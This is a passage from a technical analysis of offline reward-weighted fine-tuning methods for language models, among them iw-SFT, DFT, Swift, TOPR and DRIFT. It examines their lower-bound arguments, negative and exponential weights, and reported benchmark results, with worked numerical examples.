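Here iw-SFT beat plain fine-tuning on four of the five models. Wu and colleagues also ran it on filtered answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B itself, the setting closest to the theory because the starting model is π₀. iw-SFT reached 31.9% accuracy, compared with 24.0% for filtered fine-tuning. This is the best evidence for iw-SFT, but the weights may not explain the gain. Wu and colleagues took the other training settings from the iw-SFT paper, which uses a fifth of their learning rate for plain fine-tuning and 8 examples per update instead of 256.

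*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for a version of iw-SFT that weights each token separately. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. It scored 17.6% on AIME 2024 and 20.3% on AIME 2025 after iw-SFT, compared with 22.1% and 23.0% after plain fine-tuning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored 73.9% before fine-tuning, 54.4% after plain fine-tuning and 43.9% after iw-SFT. iw-SFT was slightly ahead only on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, with 63.7% against 63.1%. Because the weights were per token, the experiment did not test the bound for whole trajectories.

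Zhu and colleagues' own method, Proximal SFT, uses PPO's clipping. A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by, for example, 28% relative to a recent copy of the model. The copy is updated every few steps, so the model can still change a lot in total. The clipping is meant to keep each change small, not to bring a lower bound closer to V. In the same comparison, Proximal SFT with a suitable learning rate scored 22.5% on AIME 2024 and kept 71.3% on IFEval. A plain model trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate also did well, with 21.3% and 68.9%, so smaller steps seem to account for much of the benefit.

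The results for iw-SFT in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* are mixed. On medical questions, with LLaMA-2-7B and 10,000 training examples, plain fine-tuning averages 33.4%. The paper reports the iw-SFT average as 33.0% in one table and 36.3% in another. On four programming tests, iw-SFT averages 25.7%, compared with 26.4% for plain fine-tuning. iw-SFT also took 8.3 hours and 100 gigabytes of memory to train on the medical data, compared with half an hour and 39 gigabytes for plain fine-tuning.

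### A proof that DFT has a closer bound

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* tries to explain DFT with the same lower bounds. It shows that the whole-response version corresponds to a q proportional to a successful example's probability in the log times its probability under the current policy. Its main theorem states that this q gives a strictly closer bound than ordinary fine-tuning whenever the current policy gives different probabilities to different successful examples. The proof compares the two surrogates and finds that DFT's is larger.

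The theorem holds for the surrogates but not for the lower bounds, because each lower bound is a surrogate plus a constant that depends on q and so differs between the two bounds. At the start of training, when π = π₀, the ordinary bound equals V, so no lower bound can be closer.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the logging policy produces one kind of successful response with probability 0.15 and another with probability 0.05, so that V = 0.2, and training has not begun. Without the constants, the expressions in the proof are −0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning and −0.40 for DFT, which therefore appears closer to 0.2. With the constants, the ordinary bound is exactly 0.2. For DFT, q gives the two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the bound is

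1 − 0.9 · log(0.9/0.15) − 0.1 · log(0.1/0.05) ≈ −0.68

DFT's bound may still be the closer one later in training, but the theorem does not establish when.

The paper also claims that DFT drifts. It argues informally that DFT gives more weight to examples to which the model already assigns high probability, and that training on them raises their probability and therefore their weight, so the rest of the data matters less and less. The paper supports this with a measurement from medical training, where the KL divergence between the original model and the DFT model became much larger than with the other methods. The DFT model averaged 29.2%, below the original model's 31.4%. DFT also has trouble teaching a model new facts, because it gives little weight to text to which the model assigns low probability. On factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from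 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Anchored SFT adds a penalty to the DFT loss, λ · KL(π_base ‖ π), where π_base is the original model and λ is 0.05. This raised the medical average to 42.0%. On mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B and 100,000 examples, it scored 30.5%, compared with 26.0% for DFT and 19.2% for plain fine-tuning. A KL penalty alone does not explain the gain, since plain fine-tuning with one scored only 31.0% on the medical questions.

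### Whether the closer bound is the cause

The success of Anchored SFT supports stability as the explanation and, if anything, counts against the closeness of the bound. A KL divergence is never negative, so subtracting the penalty from a lower bound gives another lower bound that is further from V for the same policy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* nevertheless uses final accuracy to stand in for closeness and treats its method's higher accuracy as support for the theory, which assumes the connection that the experiment was supposed to test. The whole-response version of DFT supports the same conclusion, because it follows the exact gradient of the expected reward for a match, yet the model learned nothing.

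Moving the bound leads to a better policy in the choice between two levers and in the two-turn example, where π₀ is known and the data are plentiful. For language models, nobody measured the gap between the bound and V in these comparisons, and a closer bound has not been shown to cause better results. A direct test would start from a log of the model's own conversations, with their probabilities recorded. It would keep the learning rate, batch size and data the same, vary only how closely q follows the current policy, and estimate V from new conversations at each stage. If accuracy rose as the gap shrank, and not just because the updates had become smaller, that would support the explanation that a closer bound improves results.

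## Swift and TOPR: what happens when weights can be negative

Suppose a judge gives every reply to a prompt either 9 or 10 points. Reward-weighted fine-tuning then hardly favours the better replies, because their weight is only a ninth higher. Subtracting 9 from every score would solve this, but subtracting more than the lowest score gives some conversations a negative weight, which trains the model to avoid them. Swift, the second method from Mukherjee and colleagues, gives some conversations negative weights on every prompt where the scores differ. Negative weights can move the model much further from the logging policy than Refit does. They also remove the lower bound on V and leave J without a maximum.

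### The gain from one round of training

Le Roux's calculation showed that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but makes J pull the model back towards the logging policy.

The size of the effect follows from the formula for how much one step can improve. For one prompt and a single-turn policy that can take any form, the gain from one round is the variance of the rewards divided by their mean:

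V(π) − V(π₀) = Var(r) / V(π₀)

Adding a constant to every reward changes the mean but not the variance. Equally likely rewards of 9 and 10 have a variance of 0.25 and a mean of 9.5, so the gain is 0.25/9.5 ≈ 0.026, and the trained model gives the better reply 53% of the time. Shifting the rewards to 0 and 1 raises the gain to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the trained model then always gives the better reply.

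Mukherjee and colleagues use rewards between 9 and 10 to make a different point, that the gradient is about ten times larger than it would be if 9 were subtracted from each reward. They found a smaller difference between Refit and Swift than they expected, and suggest that the optimiser compensated for badly scaled rewards by adapting to the size of the gradient. But rescaling the gradient doesn't change the ratio between the weights, which stays at 10 to 9.

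In the ambiguous financial table example, asking which year the user meant earns 0.9 and guessing earns 0.5 on average. If training can change only how often the model asks, the amount subtracted from every reward determines where it stops:

| Amount subtracted | Probability of asking that maximises J | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.45 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.90 |
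| 0.54 (the mean reward) | No maximum | – |

The ideal amount to subtract is the average reward of the worse choice, which a developer rarely knows in advance. AsymRE, a method for training on old data, subtracts slightly less than the mean reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) show that this is equivalent to subtracting the mean and adding a fine-tuning term that pulls the model towards the policy that produced the data.

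### Swift's standardised rewards

Swift standardises the rewards of each prompt's conversations as GRPO does, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It is otherwise the same as Refit. If a prompt's three conversations earn 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the weights become 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58.

Rewards of 10, 9 and 9 give the same weights, so the offset no longer matters. Rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89 also give these weights, although a difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge's scoring. If all three rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the standardised rewards are undefined, but such a prompt provides no comparison to learn from anyway.

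Conversations with positive weights make the surrogate too low, but a negative weight reverses the inequality behind the lower bound, so conversations with negative weights make it too high. In the financial table example, subtracting the mean gives the decision to ask a total weight of 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 and the decision to guess −0.036. (With only one prompt, dividing by the standard deviation would just rescale both weights.) When the model goes from asking 10% of the time to 50%, the surrogate rises by 0.08 and V by 0.16. When it goes from 10% to 99.99%, the surrogate rises by 0.41 and V by only 0.36.

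The improvement guarantee no longer holds either. Suppose the logging policy gives the right answer with probability 0.5 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.25, and the rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong. After subtracting the mean reward, the total weights are 0.25, −0.125 and −0.125. If training lowers the probability of one wrong answer to 0.001 but raises the other to 0.599, the right answer's probability falls to 0.4. The surrogate rises by 0.53 while V falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

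### Lemmas 2 and 3

Mukherjee and colleagues support Swift with two results. Lemma 2, which concerns the online objective, states that if a policy earns the highest possible expected reward on every prompt, it also maximises the expected standardised reward. Subtracting a prompt's mean reward shifts its expected reward by a constant, and dividing by the standard deviation multiplies it by a positive number. The new objective is therefore a sum of the prompts' expected rewards with positive weights, so a policy that is best on every prompt also maximises the sum.

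They expect a language model to meet this condition at least approximately, because it is flexible and sees the prompt before it answers. The lemma does not apply if the model has to get worse on one prompt to improve on another. Suppose the logging policy succeeds on 50% of attempts at an easy prompt and 1% at a hard one, so the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1. If training lowers success on the easy prompt by five percentage points and raises it on the hard one by two, V falls but the standardised objective rises, because the loss counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the gain as 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

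Lemma 3 connects the online objective with the surrogate that Swift maximises. If the standardised rewards lie between −b and b, the two differ by at most |C₁| + C₂. C₁ is the constant from Lemma 1, now calculated with standardised rewards, and

C₂ = b · max(u − 1 − log u)

The maximum in C₂ is over all policies the model could represent, all prompts and all conversations. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that C₂ can be large but say it is of the same order as the gap in Lemma 1. However, that gap is an average over the log, while C₂ depends on the single most extreme ratio. The expected standardised reward can vary by at most 2b, and C₂ exceeds this as soon as some policy makes any one conversation more than about 4.5 times as likely as in the log, or less than about a twentieth as likely. In texts of hundreds of tokens, tiny changes to each token's probability are enough to do this.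 Lemma 3 is then true but allows any relation between the two objectives, including one where maximising the surrogate makes the model worse.

### Less noise, and a push away from the log

The other argument for Swift is that standardising makes the gradient less noisy. If rewards are at most r_max and the length of ∇log π is bounded, a standard result gives the rate at which the gradient averaged over many conversations approaches its expected value. Subtracting the mean cannot worsen this rate when rewards are non-negative, because no reward is then more than r_max from the mean. The largest weight falls from 10 to 0.5 for rewards of 9 and 10, but only from 1 to 0.99 for rewards of 0 and 1 with a 1% success rate. Mukherjee and colleagues say that dividing by the standard deviation is hard to analyse because it changes the gradient, but tends to help in practice by making the variance of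 the rewards similar across prompts.

They also concede that subtracting the mean biases the gradient unless the current policy produced the conversations. In online training, ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own conversations, so a constant multiplied by it makes no difference on average. Over logged conversations, the average is zero when π = π₀ but generally not afterwards. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, which Le Roux wrote with Marc Bellemare and others in 2025, shows what the bias does. Just as adding a constant pulls the model towards the logging policy, subtracting one pushes it away. If the constant is the mean reward, the surrogate for a single prompt becomes

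V(π₀) · [ KL(π₀ ‖ π) − KL(reward-weighted distribution ‖ π) ] + a constant

Refit has only the second divergence.

The bias is relative to the gradient of J, which already differs from the gradient of V. In the financial table example, the bias is an improvement. The next table shows how fast each objective rises with the probability of asking.

| Probability of asking | V | J, raw rewards | J, mean subtracted |
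|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 17% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −0.72 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.4 | −45 | 3.6 |

Subtracting the mean makes the gradient always point towards asking, which is the correct choice. For a single choice between two options, negative weights therefore remove Refit's main weakness, which is that it stops too early.

### A surrogate without a maximum

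The last row of the table also shows why negative weights are dangerous. As the probability of a conversation with a negative weight approaches zero, its log-probability falls towards minus infinity, so its contribution to J rises without limit.

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an exploding gradient, because the derivative of log π with respect to the probability is 1/π. But as with DFT, the derivative with respect to a token's own score never exceeds 1. The problem is that the push doesn't shrink as guesses become rarer. In the financial table example, the score for asking gets the same upward push of 0.036 whether the model guesses in half of conversations or in one in a million, whereas the gradient of V with respect to that score approaches zero as guesses disappear.

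Online training has less of this problem, because a model that rarely makes a mistake rarely generates examples of it. But a log still contains the mistake, however unlikely the model has become to make it. Replies that are not in the log have no weight, so a model can raise J by moving probability from logged mistakes to nonsense. *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (2026) shows the effect in models that design molecules. With both positive and negative weights, the training loss fell below zero and kept falling.

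Le Roux and Bellemare's team had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They then trained the model on these solutions, giving correct ones a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of −1. The model improved at first but collapsed completely during a single pass over the data. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which it was supposed to copy from the prompt's examples.

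Swift also makes a single pass, but over at most 1,500 conversations per data set instead of about 120,000 solutions. This may be why it did not collapse in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, where it often had the highest accuracy of the methods they compared.

### Tapering the weights on failures

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, or TOPR, keeps the negative examples but reduces their weight as the model learns to avoid them. Its gradient is

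E_π₀[ w · r · ∇log π(τ | x) ]

where w = 1 if the reward is zero or positive, and w = min(u, 1) if it is negative. A failure that has become a hundred times less likely than in the log has a hundredth of its original weight. A success keeps its full weight however unlikely it becomes, so the model can relearn a good solution it has almost lost. If no reward is negative, TOPR is the same as reward-weighted fine-tuning.

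The taper replaces r · (1 + log u) in the objective with r · u for failures with u below 1. As u falls to zero, r · u approaches zero instead of infinity, so the objective has an upper limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves this and shows that any minimum weight above zero for failures would remove the limit. The taper also restores a lower bound on V as long as no failure becomes more likely than it was in the log, because each failure then contributes the same amount to the objective as to V.

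In the financial table example with the mean subtracted, training with TOPR stops when the model asks 42% of the time, with an expected reward of 0.67. Training with Refit stops at 17%, with an expected reward of 0.57. TOPR does not reach the best policy here because the lucky guesses in the log keep their full weight while the wrong guesses lose theirs.

Like importance sampling, the taper requires the logging policy's probabilities. It also matters that the taper uses the ratio for the whole response, because GRPO, which scales each token by its own ratio, can collapse in a similar way. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces that collapse to failed responses that include a token the current model would almost never write. The token itself has little effect because its ratio is tiny, but the tokens after it can have ordinary ratios, so training keeps pushing them down in a context that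 the model no longer produces. Leaving out these later tokens prevented the collapse, while leaving out only the unlikely ones did not.

In the GSM8K experiment, TOPR's accuracy rose rapidly and ended well above that of PPO and of DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave much lower accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems with 32 solutions for each, TOPR almost doubled the untrained model's accuracy.

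Untapered importance sampling did as well as TOPR under the normal settings, which included a strict limit on the size of each update. With a looser limit and data containing 60% failures, importance sampling made the model worse, raising its share of unusable outputs from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved it. Compared with plain importance sampling, the taper therefore improves robustness more than peak accuracy.

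The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 480,000 examples to check solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of its verdicts that a program could not parse fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Choosing among 32 solutions by majority vote gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by the trained checker's verdicts raised this to 61.5%, compared with 56.7% for the untrained checker.

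### How much weight failures should have

When rewards are 1 and −1, subtracting a constant from them changes the relative weight of successes and failures. Le Roux, Bellemare and their colleagues tested this with two sets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct and one with 50%. In both cases, accuracy was highest when successes had about 10 to 20% of the total weight, and it fell markedly once successes had more than half.

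Subtracting the mean gives successes half of the total weight, whatever the success rate. If the finding carries over to conversations, Swift gives failures too little weight, but without a taper, giving them more would also make a collapse more likely. In a related test over several rounds of training, the team kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the data with failures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, versus 75.4% when they chose solutions at random.

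Liu and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, does not need the logging policy's probabilities. For failures, it replaces log π with π, which also prevents the surrogate from rising without limit. But if the formula applies to whole responses, as written, failures have practically no influence because the probabilities are so small. The whole-response version of DFT has the same weakness.

Their results do not show whether training on the failures helped. After training on the small model's own answers to 3,000 MATH problems, RIFT averaged 37.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks and filtered fine-tuning averaged 25.6%, but filtered fine-tuning used a learning rate five times as high. With answers to 4,000 problems from another collection, the scores were 37.7% and 35.9%. Liu and colleagues also found that a fixed weight of −0.2 for every failure scored 37.5% and standardised rewards like Swift's scored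 36.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Subtracting the current success rate

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, from September 2026, subtracts a baseline from rewards of 0 and 1 without creating negative weights. The baseline is the model's current probability of success, p, which is the constant that minimizes the mean squared reward after subtraction. A wrong solution would have a weight of −p, but the method trains only on expert solutions, which are all correct and therefore have a weight of 1 − p.

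To estimate p, the model attempts each problem twice, and the weight is 1 if neither attempt succeeds, 0.5 if one does and 0 if both do. These attempts only set the weight, and the model does not train on them. The same baseline would have the opposite effect from TOPR's taper if it were applied to logged failures, because their weight, −p, becomes more negative as the model improves.

The tests used three sizes of Qwen3 and 10,000 mathematics questions with solutions from a much larger model. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

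| Model size | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | Weighted by 1 − p | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 billion | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

The weighting matched or improved on plain fine-tuning at each size, but GRPO, with eight attempts per question, did better on the two smaller models. On the smallest model, with four attempts per question, accuracy was 24.0% with weights based on the success rate but fell to 21.4% with random weights of the same average, so smaller updates alone do not explain the gain. A simpler rule, which skipped a question only if every attempt succeeded, reached 23.8%, so the exact weight mattered little on this test.

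The method needs an automatic check of each answer and an expert solution to every problem. An expert conversation is harder to supply than an expert solution, because the user's replies depend on what the model asks.

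## DRIFT: equality with a KL-regularised objective, and where it stops

Negative weights separate good conversations from mediocre ones, but they can make training collapse. DRIFT, which Mu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is reward-weighted fine-tuning with weights of exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. These weights also separate good conversations from mediocre ones, and they are never negative. Mu and colleagues describe DRIFT as equivalent to online reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They base this claim on two exact equations about two different objectives. The objectives have the same best policy if the model can reproduce a certain distribution over conversations, which is generally impossible when users reply unpredictably.

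### Learning to correct a wrong answer

DRIFT trains a model to recover from its mistakes. The model answers a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer. After a wrong answer, the model receives a fixed message, "Incorrect. Please think again.", and makes another attempt, up to five in total. If a conversation has L attempts and E different answers, its reward is

R = 0.9ᴸ⁻¹ · s − 0.5 · (1 − E/L)

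where s is 1 if the last answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct second answer earns 0.9, and five identical wrong answers earn −0.4.

The discount and the penalty for repetition come from UFO, the online method that DRIFT is meant to replace. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO on new conversations of this kind. They had found that after ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning, a model gave the same answer all five times in 70% of its failures. They considered supervised fine-tuning inapplicable because the data set had no worked solutions. DRIFT doesn't need worked solutions because it fine-tunes on the model's own attempts.

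### Two exact equations

The objective that DRIFT aims for is the expected reward minus a penalty:

V_β(π) = V(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, which also produces the log, and a larger β makes departures from it more costly. The tilted distribution p* reweights the reference model's conversations by the exponential of their rewards:

p*(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) · exp(R/β) / Z, where Z = E_π₀[ exp(R/β) ]

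Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 for each prompt. Taking logarithms gives log p* = log π₀ + R/β − log Z, and substituting this into the definition of KL(π ‖ p*) gives

KL(π ‖ p*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − V(π)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging yields the first equation:

V_β(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p*)

It holds for every policy, and β · log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p* is the only distribution that maximises V_β.

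Suppose a model has a single attempt at a problem, solves it 20% of the time, and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At β = 0.1, a success has exp(10) ≈ 22,000 times the weight of a failure, so p* is correct 99.98% of the time. Its expected reward is almost 1 and the KL penalty is about 0.1 × log 5 ≈ 0.16, so V_β is about 0.84.

KL(π ‖ p*) is an average over new conversations from π, so Mu and colleagues reverse the order of the two distributions. KL(p* ‖ π) is an average over p*, and importance sampling turns that into an average over the log:

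E_π₀[ −w · log π(τ | x) ] = KL(p* ‖ π) + H(p*), where w = exp(R/β) / Z

The left-hand side is the weighted fine-tuning loss. H(p*), the entropy of p*, measures how spread out p* is and does not depend on π. This second equation is also exact for every policy.

Each equation therefore equates two quantities up to a constant and a scale. Neither connects V_β with the fine-tuning loss, because KL(π ‖ p*) and KL(p* ‖ π) differ by more than a constant. The loss is the negative of the surrogate J with w in place of the reward. By the reasoning of Lemma 1, applied to these weights, minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the average of exp(R/β), and that average can increase while V falls.

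### When the objectives share a best policy

Suppose p* is realisable, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it exactly. Both divergences are then zero at p* and positive everywhere else, so both objectives have the same best policy. The objectives may still rank other policies differently.

If p* is not realisable, weighted fine-tuning can fail to find the policy that maximises V_β, even with unlimited data. For example, a small model might be unable to tell two equally common kinds of problem apart when choosing between two methods that π₀ uses equally often. Method A's reward is 0.5 higher than method B's on the first kind of problem and 0.1 lower on the second. At β = 0.1, p* uses method A for 99% of the first kind and 27% of the second, but the model must use it equally often for both. Weighted fine-tuning averages the two target probabilities, so the model uses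 method A 63% of the time. The policy that maximises V_β uses it 88% of the time, because its reward is 0.2 higher on average.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes how minimising KL(π ‖ p*) tends to concentrate a policy on one solution, while minimising KL(p* ‖ π) tends to make it cover all the solutions in the target. Under DRIFT, a model that cannot represent every solution well may therefore spread its probability over them, whereas online training would concentrate it on one.

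Mu and colleagues add a result for targets that are not realisable. Close to p*, the two divergences differ by at most a constant times the cube of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The divergences shrink only with the square of that distance, so the difference between them becomes small relative to their size. For example, if two outcomes have target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the model gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergences are 0.0021 and 0.0020. If the model gives each outcome 0.5, they are 0.51 and 0.37.

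For text, however, "close" means extremely close. The proof's example of a sufficient distance is less than half the probability of the rarest conversation in the target. A single 500-token answer in which each token has probability 0.5 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The result describes what happens as the model converges on p*, but it gives no useful assurance about a model that is not yet close or can never get close.

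### Earlier forms of the argument

Earlier work on translation and speech recognition had already identified the two divergences and their common optimum. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) rewarded an output for its similarity to a reference text and trained on outputs sampled in proportion to the exponential of that reward. Their regulariser was the entropy of the model's outputs, which amounts to using a uniform reference distribution. They showed that this training and regularised reinforcement learning minimise KL divergences in opposite directions, and expressed the gap between the two divergences as a difference of two variances.

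Norouzi and colleagues could sample almost directly from the tilted distribution because their reward depended on edit distance, the number of word changes needed to turn one text into another. They estimated how many sentences lie at each distance, chose a distance with the appropriate probability, and made that many changes to the reference text. Conversations have no such shortcut, so DRIFT has to reweight samples from the reference model.

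Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, derived the same weight, exp(R/β)/Z, for single replies. They wanted to avoid new sampling and the instability of negative weights, and they report that their method converged more than five times as fast as GRPO. Their estimate of Z uses all the replies in a training batch, each multiplied by the probability that the reference model gives it for the current prompt. Replies to other prompts are usually so improbable that the estimate, as written, effectively depends only on the prompt's own reply, and that reply's reward then cancels from the weight. DRIFT instead averages exp(R/β) over several conversations that start from the same prompt.

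### What exponential weights change

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies both exp(R/β) and Z by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. This removes Refit's difficulty with scores of 9 and 10. At β = 0.1, the better reply has 22,000 times the weight of the other, just as with rewards of 0 and 1. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving β.

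Graded rewards also cause less trouble with exponential weights. In the earlier example, where a judge gives 0.6 to a wrong but well-explained answer, the logging policy is correct 20% of the time, and weighting by the reward raises this to only 29%. Exponential weights at β = 0.1 count a correct answer 55 times as much as a wrong one, which raises it to 93% if training can remove the mistakes.

Each prompt has its own Z. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, the weight of a success is close to 1 divided by the prompt's success rate, so training favours the logarithm of the success rate. Dividing each reward by its prompt's average has the same effect.

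### When the user's replies are random

DRIFT's feedback message never varies, so a conversation's probability depends only on the model, and a flexible enough model can reproduce p*. Mu and colleagues state this assumption and leave random human feedback to future work.

When the user's replies are random, the probability of a conversation includes a factor p(yₜ | x, τₜ₋₁, aₜ) for each reply. Multiplying by exp(R/β) raises the probability of every successful conversation, including those that succeeded because the user happened to say something helpful. The tilted distribution therefore also changes the conditional probabilities of the user's replies, which the model cannot control.

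Consider two opening messages that the reference model sends equally often. After the first, the conversation succeeds with probability 0.9, and after the second with probability 0.5. Success depends only on the user's reply and earns 1, while failure earns 0. Weighting by reward gives the messages total weights of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the trained model sends the better message with probability 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.643. Its expected reward is

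V = 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 ≈ 0.757

although always sending the better message would earn 0.9.

Exponential weights hardly change this result. At β = 0.1, failures have almost no weight, but successes after the first and second messages are still in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5. Under p*, the second message succeeds 99.995% of the time, so it looks nearly as good as the first.

| Policy | Probability of the better message | V |
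|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.700 |
| Weighted by R, or by exp(R/0.1) | 64% | 0.757 |
| Maximises V_β at β = 0.1 | 98% | 0.893 |
| Best possible | 100% | 0.900 |

The last two policies are close together because the regularised objective averages over the user's replies before taking the exponential. Its best policy multiplies the odds of the better message by exp(0.9/β) / exp(0.5/β) = exp(4) ≈ 55. Weighted fine-tuning takes the exponential of each conversation's reward first and then averages, so it multiplies the odds by about 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A smaller β cannot raise this factor above 1.8.

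The first equation still holds, since the user's probabilities cancel from KL(π ‖ π₀) and the algebra is unchanged. But p* is not realisable, because no policy can make this user as helpful as p* requires. The two divergences therefore have different minimisers, however capable the model is.

Exponential weights can make a model worse. In the financial table example, asking which year the user meant always earns 0.9, while guessing earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The model cannot know the intended year in advance, so the year belongs to the environment. At β = 0.1, a conversation in which the model asks has a weight proportional to exp(9) ≈ 8,100. A correct guess has exp(10) ≈ 22,000 and a wrong one has 1, so guesses average about 11,000. A reference model that asks 10% of the time will therefore ask 7.6% of the time after training, and V will fall from 0.54 to 0.53. Weighting by the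 reward itself raises the asking rate to 17%, and Lemma 1 guarantees that V does not fall. The policy that maximises V_β asks 86% of the time.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to an assumption that the agent can influence its environment, subject to a penalty. Such an agent would remove the bad outcomes of a risky action, so the method overrates risky actions. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) likewise describes the method as assuming that the next states will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. Levine corrects this by keeping the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary, which leads back to the regularised objective.

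Methods that imitate successful trajectories have the same weakness, and more data does not fix it. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied models that learn to predict which action preceded a given reward and are then conditioned on a high reward. In their simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards. The policy that generated the data chose all three equally often. A third of the episodes with a reward of exactly 1 came from an action whose average reward is −2.5, so a model that imitates those episodes gets an average reward of −0.17.

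Their main theorem gives the condition under which such a model, with unlimited data, can reliably reach a target. The condition is that knowing the target was reached does not change the probabilities of what the environment did. When success in a conversation depends on the user, it rarely meets this condition, and Paster and colleagues name conversation as an example of a task with random outcomes.

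Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories by features that carry no information about luck and gives each trajectory its group's average reward. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, it scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for a model that used the individual rewards. In the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57. A similar change to DRIFT would estimate the average reward that follows each message and exponentiate that average. But almost every message in a log of free text is unique, so a second model would have to predict the average reward.

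### Training on the last answer only

The second equation puts a conversation's weight on every message in it, but DRIFT trains only on the last answer, with everything before it as context. The conversation stops at the first correct answer, so all earlier answers were wrong, and a high weight on them would teach the model to repeat those mistakes. Mu and colleagues call training on only the last answer an approximation, and show that it changes the average gradient by at most the product of the largest weight, the largest gradient of a single answer, and the average number of omitted answers. With weights as high as 16, this bound may not be small.

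The rule also turns most of DRIFT into filtered fine-tuning. A conversation ends before the fifth attempt only if the answer is correct, so every training example for the first four attempts is correct and wrong answers enter the data only at the fifth.

Suppose a model has two attempts at each problem, and solves 40% of problems on the first and 20% of the rest on the second. Under the theorem's tilted distribution at β = 0.1, 10% of conversations still begin with a wrong answer, because those conversations end with a reward of 0.9. Training on last answers departs from the theorem by leaving these mistakes out of the examples the model imitates. If the model could learn to solve every problem, it would learn to do so on the first attempt. In that case, the departure brings the model closer to the highest expected reward.

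Mu and colleagues compared the two versions using the same conversations and weights. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on the last answer gave higher accuracy than training on all answers, and accuracy fluctuated less during training.

The argument for DRIFT's rule depends on the earlier turns being failures. But a clarifying question is an earlier turn that makes the later success possible. On the financial table, DRIFT's rule would train the model on the answer that follows the question but not on the question itself. Refit gives both the same weight.

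### Estimating Z, and problems with no success

Mu and colleagues generate 16 conversations per problem and estimate Z by averaging exp(R/β) over them. They also derive a formula for how many conversations would guarantee a given accuracy. If half of the conversations earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the formula gives about 740 conversations to estimate Z to within 10% with 95% confidence at β = 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, but the typical error with 16 conversations is still about 25%.

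The error is more serious for problems that are rarely solved. If the success rate is 10%, all 16 conversations fail 18.5% of the time. The estimate of Z is then at most 1, although the true value is about 2,200, and failures that should have a weight of about 0.0005 have an average weight of 1.

The published algorithm has no step that removes problems without a single success. Dividing by the estimate makes the 16 weights average exactly 1 for every problem, so each of these problems has the same total weight as any other, and all of it goes to wrong fifth answers. The weights among the failures depend on the penalty for repetition. A conversation with five different wrong answers counts exp(4) ≈ 55 times as much as one that gives the same wrong answer five times.

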